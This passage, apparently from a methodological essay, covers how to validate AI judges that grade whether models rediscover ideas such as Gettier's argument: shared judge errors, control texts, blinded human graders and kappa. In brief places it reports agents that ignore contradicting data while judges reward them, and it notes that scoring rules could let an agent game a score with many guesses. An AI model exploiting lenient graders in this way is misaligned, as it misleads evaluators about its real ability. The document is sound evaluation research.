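These remedies work because each judge favours a different set of systems, but all the judges have been exposed to the target idea. GPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained on text about Gettier, so a sentence that leads one of them to credit an essay with his argument will probably lead the others to do the same. If all three credit an essay with an argument it doesn't make, a vote among them will confirm the error.

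A small example shows the effect. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of the essays that come close to Gettier's argument without stating it. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of nine will rarely be wrong about the same essay. Now suppose instead that 10 of every 100 such essays fool every judge, and that each judge independently errs on one in nine of the other 90. Each judge still wrongly accepts 20% overall, but the majority does much worse:

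| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding judges would eventually bring the false-match rate close to zero if their errors were independent, but with shared errors it can't fall below 10%. Requiring all nine judges to agree wouldn't help either, because all nine wrongly mark some of the same essays as matches.

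The second column of errors is closer to what researchers have found. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of several sets. In two of the sets, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. That task is much like deciding whether an essay asserts, contradicts or omits a component of the target idea. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people.

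Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first set φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. In the invented example φ is about 0.44, slightly higher than in Kohli's data.

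All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of all the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the second set, the best single judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%.

Nobody could have known beforehand which judge would be best, because Qwen3-32B was best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A panel is still reasonable protection against accidentally choosing a poor judge. About half of the errors that all nine judges made on the first set came from seeing contradictions too often, which isn't over-reading. Kohli's results therefore show that judges share errors, but don't establish that over-reading is one of them.

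Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time.

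Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel's weaker judges with stronger ones may therefore make each verdict more accurate but the verdicts less independent of one another.

### A vintage model as judge

A vintage model could be a more independent judge. Talkie's training text ends in 1930, so it should not include Gettier's 1963 paper or the textbooks that came after it. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related, because they were trained on the web either directly or through other models' output. A model trained on old books would probably make different mistakes from theirs.

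Levine and colleagues, the team behind talkie, write that feedback from a modern AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and they hope that larger vintage models can eventually replace Claude as the judge in training. That judge has to recognise a helpful answer in the style of its period. Grading rediscovery is a different and probably harder task, because the judge has to compare an essay with an idea from after the judge's own period.

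The vintage model has to see the reference to make that comparison, and this alone could lead it to over-read. But it would lack the later arguments and examples that a modern judge has learned. It might also misunderstand the reference, since modern philosophers use "justified" more technically than most writers of 1930 did.

Talkie may also be too weak to judge well. Levine and colleagues trained a *modern twin* on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, though removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic. But the twin is far weaker than the models that testers now use as judges, and a judge that can't follow an argument may accept or reject essays for irrelevant reasons.

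In the two-step procedure, the first reader summarises the essay without seeing the reference. A vintage model might be more useful in this role, because it couldn't recognise Gettier's argument. It shouldn't summarise its own essays, because self-preference could affect the result. A different vintage model would be better, although one trained on the same old books would share some of the habits and gaps of the model that wrote the essay.

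Talkie and its twin could also help measure over-reading. A tester could ask both to grade essays that come close to an idea without stating it, using some ideas from before 1931 and some from after. Both models could know the older ideas, but only the twin could know the later ones. If the twin wrongly accepts more essays than talkie does, but only for the later ideas, its knowledge of those ideas is the likely cause. The tester would first need to check that both models can tell an explicit statement of an idea from unrelated text, because models of this size may fail even at that.

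## Testing the judge on texts that lack the idea

Testers usually try a judge on a few clear examples, which are not enough to show that it works. Almost any model can accept an essay that explains Gettier's argument and reject one about beekeeping, but most of the texts in a rediscovery test fall somewhere between those two.

Suppose a tester gives a judge 100 texts, of which 45 state the idea, 45 are about something else, and 10 come close to the idea without stating it. A judge that grades the 90 clear texts correctly and accepts all 10 close ones is right 90% of the time. If a system then writes 100 essays that all come close without stating the idea, the same judge will wrongly count all 100 as rediscoveries. High accuracy can also hide the opposite fault, since a judge that rejects every essay grades 98 of 100 correctly when only 2 state the idea.

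The tester needs to know the judge's false-match rate on texts that resemble the ones under test. To measure it, the tester collects similar control texts that lack the idea, mixes them with the candidate texts, and counts how many of the controls the judge accepts.

### Controls that should fail

The easiest control to set up is to pair each candidate text with the reference for a different idea. In a test with ten target ideas, each essay has nine wrong references. If the judge finds Gettier's argument in an essay on gravitation, it isn't comparing the two texts and may be rewarding good writing instead. The control is harder to pass when the wrong reference describes a closely related idea. Someone should check the pairs, because an essay may happen to state the idea in a reference meant to be wrong for it.

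Real writing from before the discovery is closer to what a vintage model produces. For Gettier's argument, the tester could use passages about knowledge and opinion published before 1963. A false match on one of these suggests that the judge is reading a later idea into old prose. Somebody may have had the idea before 1963, though, so a person has to compare each passage with the rubric. Obscure passages are best, because the judge has probably seen famous ones, such as Russell's clock, alongside later commentary.

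Near misses use the target idea's vocabulary to state a rival theory. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) lists several for a test in which models had to work out Aristotle's mechanics from everyday observations. In one, heavier bodies fall faster because of a greater gravitational force. Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster, but the explanation is Newton's. In another, an arrow keeps flying because of momentum carried from the bow. A judge that accepts such texts is either matching vocabulary or supplying the missing part from its own knowledge. The tester should write some near misses for each component of the target idea, so that the errors show which component the judge tends to fill in.

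Fluent, vague paragraphs test most directly whether the judge reads the idea into a text that lacks it. Such a paragraph might include the sentence "Perhaps our reasons and the truth have never been quite as close as we suppose." If the judge finds Gettier's argument in that sentence, it has supplied the argument itself. A language model can write many such paragraphs, but it may know the target idea and include it. Its prompt should name only the subject, and a person should check that the results lack the idea.

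The last kind is a text that lists every option. It might set out a dozen positions on knowledge, including the right one, and endorse none of them. A judge that accepts it is checking only whether the idea appears in the text.

### Controls that should pass

A judge that rejects every text has a false-match rate of zero, so the tester also needs positive controls, which state the idea. The most useful ones avoid its famous terms. Here is one for Gettier's argument:

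A stationmaster gives a traveller last year's timetable, which lists the traveller's train as leaving at noon. This year's train happens to leave at noon too. The traveller's opinion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know when his train leaves. It is therefore wrong to define knowing as holding a true opinion on good grounds.

This passage contains all four components without the words "justified" or "belief". A judge that misses the idea here probably depends on the textbook wording. The tester should write some positive controls in the style of the candidate texts and put some inside longer essays, since the judge may overlook a few sentences in 8,000 words.

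Changing one sentence can turn a positive control into a near miss. Replacing the last sentence with advice that travellers check the date on their timetables removes the conclusion about the definition. Changing the third sentence to say that the traveller does know when his train leaves makes the text contradict the third component. The rest of the text stays the same in each case, so a judge that still reports a match is ignoring the component that changed.

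### How many controls to use

Sixty controls of each kind is a reasonable start. A judge with a true false-match rate of 5% would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of making no false matches on 60 texts. If a judge makes none, a rate much above 5% is therefore unlikely, but the rate could still be about 5%. In general, if a judge makes no false matches on n texts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This upper limit is about 15% with 20 controls, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

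Even a 5% false-positive rate can be too high. If a system states the idea in 2 of every 100 essays, a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of the other 98 will report about five false matches and at most two real ones.

The results below are invented. The last column gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence.

| Control texts | Number | Wrong verdicts | True error rate could be as high as |
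|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate text with the wrong reference | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Writing from before the discovery | 60 | 1 | 8% |
| Near misses | 60 | 12 | 30% |
| Vague paragraphs | 60 | 3 | 12% |
| Lists of every option | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| The idea in other words (should pass) | 60 | 6 | 19% |

The judge wrongly accepted 16 of the 300 texts that lack the idea (5.3%), but it accepted 20% of the near misses among them. A system that has almost found the idea may write almost only near misses, so the tester should report the error rate for each kind of text separately, then read a sample of the candidate texts to see which kind they most resemble.

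These limits assume that the texts are independent. Sixty edits of the timetable story would give the tester much less information than sixty different stories, and grading one text sixty times would show only how consistent the judge is. The tester also can't use the same controls to improve the prompt and to measure the final error rate, because a prompt adjusted until the judge grades sixty particular texts correctly may still fail on others. The tester should set aside half of the controls until the prompt is final.

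### Judges in worlds with different laws

A judge that does well on controls for one idea may do badly on controls for another. The clearest evidence is Zhang's study, in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of three worlds and had to infer the rules. One world followed Aristotle's mechanics. In another, force produced speed instead of acceleration, so an object stopped as soon as the push ended. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrank by 1% per second.

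A Claude model and a GPT model judged each answer separately. They disagreed so often in all three worlds that a human audit had to settle the disagreements. The table shows how often the audit sided with each judge:

| World | Disagreements | Claude judge right | GPT judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force produces speed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

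The better judge for Aristotle's mechanics was the worse one for the other two worlds. The numbers are small, and one misunderstood criterion could account for many of a judge's errors. Each world also had its own criteria, so the change of physics may not be the only cause. Still, the reversal is large enough that a tester should run new controls for each target idea.

The table doesn't give either judge's false-match rate. The audit covered only disagreements, so it missed any error that both judges made. The totals also combine wrong rejections with wrong acceptances.

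In Decay World, many of the GPT judge's errors made it too strict. Models had to describe the world without using certain words, such as "friction" and "damping", and the judge had to check for those exact words. It sometimes reported a forbidden word that wasn't in the answer, and more often flagged a word that was in the answer but wasn't forbidden. Zhang found one of these two faults in 16 of the judge's 18 disputed verdicts. The audit agreed with six of the 18, so at least four verdicts were right for a faulty reason.

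This resembles over-reading, although here it counted against the answer. The descriptions said that friction and similar causes were absent, so almost any answer would suggest the forbidden words. Searching the answer for each reported word would catch only the words the judge invented.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five more invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, keeps the rules secret so that future models won't learn them. GPT and Gemini models vote on how many of the rules an agent's final theory contains. ARIA reports that different models have so far given the same scores, and that people have checked many of the results.

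That agreement is encouraging, but judges can share errors, and the scoring could let those errors raise an agent's score. Wrong rules carry no penalty, so an agent could submit fifty guesses. ARIA doesn't count partly correct rules, but that helps only if the judges can recognise them. It also scores each model on its best run of three. Suppose the judges wrongly credit a missing rule 5% of the time, and an agent finds none of the five rules in any run. If the errors are independent, the chance that its best run scores above zero is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Good controls would include a theory listing fifty plausible but wrong rules, and a theory from one world graded against another world's rules.

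Reports from a world with nothing to discover can also serve as realistic controls. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twelve models explored simulated rooms, most of which had one altered law of physics. One room followed ordinary physics, and there the judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming a law that didn't exist or offering an explanation the evidence didn't support. For example, one model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

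Reports like that would make good control texts because they use real observations to argue for a discovery that isn't there. The 13 rejections show how often the explorers made unsupported claims, but not how many false claims the judge accepted.

### Judges that reward answers the evidence contradicts

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited data much as a tester might edit the timetable story. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells and made several versions of each dataset. They left the evidence intact in one version, removed the evidence for the right answer in another, and reversed it in a third so that the data supported a different answer. AI agents then analysed each version without being told about the edits.

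One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The usual answer is PECAM1. In the reversed version, Zhang and Li swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, so an agent that followed the data would answer PAX7. On that version, 11 of the 16 runs still gave PECAM1.

Zhang and Li gave two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the question, the original answer key, a shortened record of the agent's work and its final answer. They measured how often a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that didn't, counting ties as half. This figure would be near 1 for a good judge and 0.5 for one that scored at random. It was 0.12 for the Claude judge and 0.10 for the GPT judge, so both strongly favoured the runs that ignored the data.

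In one case, an agent found that a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells was most active in cone cells. It decided the data must be mislabelled and answered "rods" from what it called "known biology". The Claude judge gave it 6 out of 10.

The judges had the original key and didn't know that the data had changed, so they were mostly following their reference. The result therefore doesn't show that they over-read. The mistake was treating a match with the reference as if it showed that the analysis supported the answer. The same mistake can occur in a rediscovery test if a system gets credit for a correct conclusion that it reached by another route.

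Zhang and Li tried three remedies:

- They let agents answer that the data were insufficient. With the evidence removed, the credit that Claude agents received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. With the evidence reversed, it fell only from 30% to 21%, because the data did then support an answer.
- They told the judges that matching the key was not enough, and that an answer had to follow from the agent's own analysis. The judges' figures rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and from 0.10 to 0.73, but they still gave some undeserved credit when the evidence was missing.
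- For synthetic problems with numerical answers, they checked whether an agent's answer changed in the right way when the data did. In one problem, swapping two groups should have turned 2.40 into −2.40. An agent's estimate went from 1.87 to −1.87. The usual grader gave it zero both times because 1.87 was too far from 2.40, although the agent had followed the change exactly.

No remedy fixed every failure, and only the new prompt changed how the judges graded. Zhang and Li did not compare the judges with human graders, so it is unclear how accurate the improved scores were.

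This problem is easier to see when a conclusion's correctness and the evidence for it are graded separately, as Yang and colleagues did in the rooms with altered laws. GPT-6 Astra's reports passed the evidence check 97.6% of the time but identified the law in only 19.0% of runs. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, and none of its reports passed the evidence check. The judge came from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison should be repeated with another company's judge.

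Zhang and Li also replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. A tester could replace a theory's familiar terms with neutral labels in both the candidate text and the reference to see whether the judge's verdicts change. This won't always hide the idea. The models still recognised one study from its background description, and a judge may recognise Gettier's argument from its structure.

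### Checking a law against new observations

The strongest protection against over-reading is a check that doesn't require reading the explanation, such as the test on new particles that Wiemann and colleagues run alongside the judge's score. The two measures agree only moderately across the eleven models tested. Ranking the models by average explanation score and by average prediction error gives a rank correlation of about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of that correlation comes from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, which did best on both measures. Among the other eight models it is only about 0.08, though some of their prediction errors are very uncertain.

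The ranking of the two best models also depends on the measure. GPT-5.5's average error was about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's (0.002 compared with 0.01), but Claude scored slightly higher for explanation (0.61 compared with 0.59) and passed both checks more often (in 26.4% of attempts compared with 21.7%).

Such averages can't show how often the judge gave undeserved credit. To find out, the tester should count the runs in which the judge gave an explanation full marks but the law predicted badly. Some of these will be due to coding mistakes, and the tester should read the rest to check whether the judge credited an idea that the explanation doesn't contain.

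*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. It tested agents on simulated systems, some based on published scientific laws and others on altered versions of those laws. On one set of altered laws, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.815 out of 1 for its explanations but 0.060 for its predictions, and it recovered the exact law in 1.4% of runs. A prediction score of 0.5 means that the average error equals the allowed tolerance.

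The judge may have been right about those explanations. Its rubric covered whether the text described the effects correctly, gave a valid comparison and stayed within the evidence. A text can do most of that without stating the exact law, so the high score may reflect a loose rubric more than the judge reading the law into the text. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the tested models.

As a control on their prediction check, Zhao and colleagues did the numerical equivalent of grading a text against the wrong reference. They tested each original law on data from its altered version, and each altered law on data from the original. Every law failed, as it should.

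The grader still has to assess the explanation. Zhao and colleagues note that strong models often fitted a polynomial, a flexible formula that can follow the data closely without expressing the law behind it.

### Applying a philosophical idea to new cases

In philosophy, the nearest equivalent is to ask the system to apply its idea to a case it hasn't discussed. The tester first saves the essay, then asks short yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were set in advance. A program can check the replies, so the judge doesn't have to interpret them.

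One case is rarely enough. If the tester asks whether the traveller with last year's timetable knows when his train leaves, someone with Gettier's idea will say no. But so will someone who thinks that knowledge requires conclusive evidence. A second traveller, with a correct and current timetable, helps to separate the two views:

| View | Old timetable: does he know? | Current timetable: does he know? |
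|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is justified true belief | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge requires conclusive evidence | No | No |
| Gettier's argument | No | Yes |

Gettier's argument doesn't strictly require the second "yes", but it gives no reason to answer "no". A bigger problem is that most people would give the same answers without any theory of knowledge. The tester should ask the system the same questions in a new conversation that doesn't include the essay. If the answers don't change, they are little evidence of whether the essay contained the idea.

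The check works better for an idea with surprising consequences. John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Suppose one set of institutions gives three equal-sized groups incomes of 20, 30 and 40, and another gives them 19, 100 and 200. Many people would choose the second, but the principle favours the first because its poorest group gets 20 instead of 19. If a system states the principle and then chooses the second for its higher total, it has either misunderstood the principle or failed to apply it.

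The questions can also give the idea away. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy to a result in geometry by asking him questions, and readers still argue over how much the boy worked out for himself. Similarly, asking whether the timetable case refutes a definition of knowledge gives away most of Gettier's argument. A failed essay should therefore never be regraded as a match because of good answers to the questions.

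Philosophers also disagree about the right answers to some cases. In a well-known example, a driver sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, and philosophers dispute whether he knows it is a barn. The tester should leave out cases like this, or the answer key will favor one side.

Even perfect answers show only that the system can use the idea when asked. They don't show whether the essay states it, so the tester should report the two results separately.

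## Comparing the judge with blinded human graders

A tested system may be vague in ways that nobody thought to include in the control texts, so the tester also needs people to grade a sample of the candidate texts. The tester then has to work out how much their agreement with the judge proves.

A small test may not need a judge. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, checked by hand whether three models had found six known software flaws. Six of the 54 attempts matched. David and Gervais also had an automatic grader but kept its scores out of their main results because keywords couldn't reliably distinguish the target flaw from another flaw in the same file. Comparing a judge with people usually takes about 100 texts, so a tester with only 54 should have people grade them all.

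### What to hide from the graders

A paper that describes its human grading as blinded may have hidden any of four things:

- Who wrote the text. Graders may read a vague sentence more kindly if they know that a strong model wrote it.
- What the judge decided. A grader who has just read the judge's verdict and reasons will tend to look for the same things in the text.
- Which experimental condition the text came from. One model may write some essays with a hint and others without, so hiding its name doesn't hide this. Graders who know which essays had the hint will expect more matches there. They also shouldn't know which texts are controls.
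- What the target idea is. A grader who has never met the idea can't complete a vague argument from memory.

In most published validations, the human graders don't know who wrote each answer or what verdict the judge gave, but they do know the target idea. Du and Chung's expert, an author of the puzzle paper, already knew the target. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the source of each answer and the judge's verdict from five experts, but showed them the correct law beside each answer.

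The target idea is harder to hide, because graders need something to compare the text with. One solution is to give them a list of short statements, some from the target idea and some from other ideas. For Gettier's argument, the list might include "a person can hold a true opinion on good grounds and still not know it" and "nobody knows anything without conclusive evidence". Graders mark whether the text asserts, contradicts or omits each statement, without knowing which ones come from the target. Reading a statement may still prompt a grader to see it in the text. Having someone summarise the text before anyone compares it with the reference would avoid this.

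A specialist in the theory of knowledge would recognise Gettier in such a list, so the graders should be careful readers from other fields, such as lawyers or historians. To check that they don't know the idea, the tester can show them twenty ideas, including the target, and ask which they have met before.

### Why agreement with an expert is not enough

Knowing the answer may lead the judge to see it in essays that only hint at it, and expert graders can make the same mistake. Suppose that 10 of 100 essays state Gettier's argument and another 15 only hint at it. If the judge and a philosopher who has taught Gettier for years both accept these 25 and reject the rest, they agree on every essay, but 15 of the matches are false. A lawyer who has never heard of Gettier might accept only the 10 that state the argument, and the tester could then reread the 15 on which she and the philosopher disagree.

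Something similar happened in the Thai bar exam study, where the strict examiner and the model judges made the same mistake about a section number. The hindsight experiments suggest that telling experts to set their knowledge aside probably wouldn't solve the problem.

The person who made the discovery may be an especially risky choice of grader. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had generated from the research puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, and thought those ideas more likely to be true. They were rating the ideas' quality rather than judging whether a text contained their finding, so the result shows only that authors aren't neutral about ideas like theirs. An author grading a rediscovery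 might accept a vague version of the finding or insist on an exact one.

Graders who don't know the target may instead miss an idea expressed in technical language or fail to follow a long argument. The tester can measure how often this happens by giving them control texts that state the idea. If they reject a fifth of those, some of their disagreements with the judge are probably their own mistakes. Ideally, experts and graders who don't know the target should grade the same texts. When only the experts agree with the judge, the tester should check whether they understood something difficult or filled in something the text left out.

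### Running the comparison

The steps below assume that the judge has already graded every candidate text.

1. Draw about 100 texts that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, at random within each group. Record how many texts each group contained, because the later correction of the match rate depends on it.
2. Add some control texts, including near misses and plain statements of the idea.
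3. Recruit at least three graders who don't know the target idea and, for comparison, two or more who do. Train them on texts about a different idea, so that the training doesn't reveal the target.
4. Remove names, verdicts and any sentence that repeats a hint from the prompt. Give each grader the texts in a different random order.
5. Have the graders work alone and copy out a passage for every component they mark as asserted. Save these grades before anyone discusses them, and calculate agreement from them. Grades given after a discussion partly measure who argued better.
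6. Let graders who disagree compare the passages they copied. This should settle cases where one of them overlooked a sentence. If they still disagree, another uninformed grader reads the text and decides. An expert may explain what a word meant but doesn't vote. Texts that stay ambiguous count as non-matches, as they do for the judge.
7. Afterwards, ask the graders to guess who wrote each text, which condition it came from and which idea the test was about. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding failed.

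The graders should settle their disagreements without seeing the judge's verdicts. Otherwise they may use the verdicts to break ties, which would inflate the final grades' agreement with the judge.

### Agreement, kappa and rare matches

*Raw agreement* is the share of texts to which two graders give the same grade. In this invented example, the judge and a group of people grade 200 texts drawn at random from all the candidate texts:

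| | Humans: match | Humans: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: match | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Judge: no match | 2 | 172 | 174 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 8 + 172 = 180 texts, or 90%. That sounds good, but a judge that rejected every text would reach 95%.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

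κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the raw agreement, 0.90. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the two would agree if each accepted the same share of texts but chose them at random. The judge accepts 13% of the texts and the humans accept 5%. By chance, both would accept a text 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.65% of the time, and both would reject one 0.87 × 0.95 = 82.65% of the time. That makes p_e about 0.833, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or about 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge that rejects everything would get 0.

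Kappa is more informative than the 90% agreement rate, but it treats false matches and missed matches alike. The judge finds 26 matches and the humans find 10, with 8 in common, so the humans confirm only 31% of the judge's matches. The judge's match rate is 13%, compared with 5% for the humans. If the two totals were swapped, kappa would still be 0.40, but the humans would confirm 8 of the judge's 10 matches, and the judge's main fault would be missing 18 others.

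The judge's false-match rate is only 9.5% (18 of 190), but matches are rare in this sample. If half the texts stated the idea and the judge's error rates stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.70 and the humans would confirm nearly 90% of the judge's matches. A kappa measured on a balanced sample can therefore overstate how reliable a judge is on a test where matches are rare.

The most useful figure from such a test is the share of the judge's matches that the humans confirm. If they confirm 8 of 26, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%. Confirming 31 of 100 narrows the range to 23–41%, so the sample should include extra texts that the judge accepted. The judge's misses are harder to measure because only about 1% of the texts it rejects here contain the idea.

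### What published validations have found

The validation by Huang and colleagues comes close to testing rediscovery grading. They tested 14 models on 118 scientific problems. In one setting, they changed the structure of a published law, generated data from the new version, and asked the models to recover it. GPT-5.4-mini scored how well each submitted formula matched the hidden law on a five-level scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (complete recovery). It also checked formulas fitted to real data against a list of scientific requirements. In a separate task, models wrote a formula from memory and GPT-4.1 judged whether it matched the published one.

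For each task, five researchers with scientific training independently graded 135 answers, 15 from each of nine models. Huang and colleagues spread the sample evenly across the judge's own grades, so it contained plenty of apparent successes. They then compared the judge with the majority of the five:

| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Kappa, judge and human majority | Kappa, pairs of humans (range) |
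|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a formula written from memory matches the published law | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Whether a formula meets the scientific requirements | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| How much of the hidden law a formula recovers | 66.7% | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

In each case, the judge's agreement with the majority fell within the range for pairs of humans, though only just for the scientific requirements.

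In the last row, exact agreement is modest but kappa is high because Huang and colleagues used a weighted version there, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-level scale, a one-level disagreement receives a sixteenth of the maximum penalty, and 43 of the 45 disagreements were by one level. These disagreements have little effect on an average score, but they matter if the tester counts only complete recoveries, because a formula with most of the added terms is one level below a complete one.

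These results are good evidence that a model can compare formulas about as well as trained people. They are weaker evidence about over-reading, because a formula either contains a term or doesn't, the judge could run code to check how a formula behaved, and the experts also saw the law they were looking for. Huang and colleagues note that the figures come from a deliberately balanced sample, so they don't measure the judge's average agreement with people across all its grades.

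Some human checks cover the data extracted from papers instead of the grading. For *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models had to compose the hypothesis of a published paper from its research question and the earlier papers that inspired it. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 5 on how well it covered the hypothesis's key points. Five doctoral students checked whether software had correctly extracted the question, the inspirations and the hypothesis from 62 papers, and found serious errors in five. This check is worth doing, since two of the five errors were in the hypothesis, which serves as the reference. But the main text reports no human check of the match scores, and *Reconstruction* also lacks one.

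Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found much less agreement between judges and people. In each of 50 pairs of research questions, one question came from a published paper and GPT-5.5 wrote the other. Two blinded experts and two model judges chose the less obvious question in each pair, with ties allowed. The two experts agreed on 60% of the pairs and the two judges on 52%, but an expert and a judge agreed on only 22–40%. One expert chose the paper's question in 78% of the pairs and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52%.

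The totals for each grader make it possible to calculate kappa, which is about 0.21 for the two experts and between 0.03 and 0.06 for every pairing of an expert with a judge. The experts and judges had opposite preferences overall, and they agreed on individual pairs hardly more than chance would predict given those preferences. The two experts also agreed only weakly with each other.

These figures can't serve as estimates for a rediscovery test, because whether a question is obvious is partly a matter of taste and the graders had no reference that settled it. The two judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with either expert, so agreement between judges can't replace a comparison with people. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap without being original. If the judges rewarded that form, they gave credit for how a question was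 written rather than for its originality.

In a task closer to rediscovery, Sinhahajari and colleagues also had model judges score from 0 to 4 how closely a generated question matched the one the paper had pursued. Even the best of five questions averaged only 1.00 to 1.33, depending on the model that wrote them, where 1 means the same broad topic but a different question. The judges don't seem to have been too lenient here. But the experts rated only how obvious the questions were, so their ratings can't be used to check the match scores.

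### How much agreement is enough

The usual standard is that a judge should agree with human graders about as well as they agree with each other. Agreement between human graders varies by task, so no single value of kappa makes a judge acceptable.

Comparing the judge with human graders is fair only if both are measured against the same standard. Suppose half the texts state the idea, and five graders are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 82% of the texts, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Their majority will be right 99% of the time. A judge that is right only 83% of the time will agree with that majority on 82% of the texts, for a kappa of 0.65. The judge and the graders look equally good by kappa, even though the judge makes 17 errors per 100 texts and each grader makes 10.

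Huang and colleagues compared their judges with the experts' majority vote but compared the experts with each other in pairs, so the judges may be somewhat worse than the individual experts. They also compared the judges with each expert separately, which is the fairer comparison, and found kappas between 0.66 and 0.88, similar to the range for pairs of experts.

Both comparisons should also use the same texts. Bao and colleagues found that model judges' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' own ratings. Their human benchmark came from conference reviews, where two reviewers preferred the same one of two submissions 61% of the time. Those were different people judging different texts, so the 61% doesn't show how well two scientists would have agreed about the AI-generated ideas.

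Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a statistical test. It needs at least three human graders, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough:

1. Set one person aside. For each text, calculate what share of the remaining people agree with the judge, and what share agree with the person set aside.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
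3. The judge beats that person if its count, as a percentage of the texts, is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the people are experts and 10 when they are crowd-workers.
4. Repeat this for each person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

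The basic test is unsuitable when matches are rare, as the judge from the 200-text example shows. If three experts agree on every text, each scores 100%. The judge agrees with them on 180 texts, so it scores 90%. With the allowance for experts, it only has to score significantly above 80%, so it passes even though 69% of its matches are false. A judge that rejected every text would score 95% and also pass.

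Calderon and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where people had given 89% of a set of summaries the top score for factual consistency. The small model Mistral-v3, which also gave mostly top scores, passed the test on these ratings, while most other models failed. Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that weights the grades by how common they are. A tester who expects few matches should use it.

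Disagreement among the human graders can also make a good judge fail, because when the remaining people contradict each other, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the person set aside is closer to them. Calderon and colleagues see some value in this, because a failure may alert the tester to unclear instructions or unqualified graders. But weak graders can make the test too easy. With three graders, the judge has to beat only two, so it can pass while doing worse than the most careful grader.

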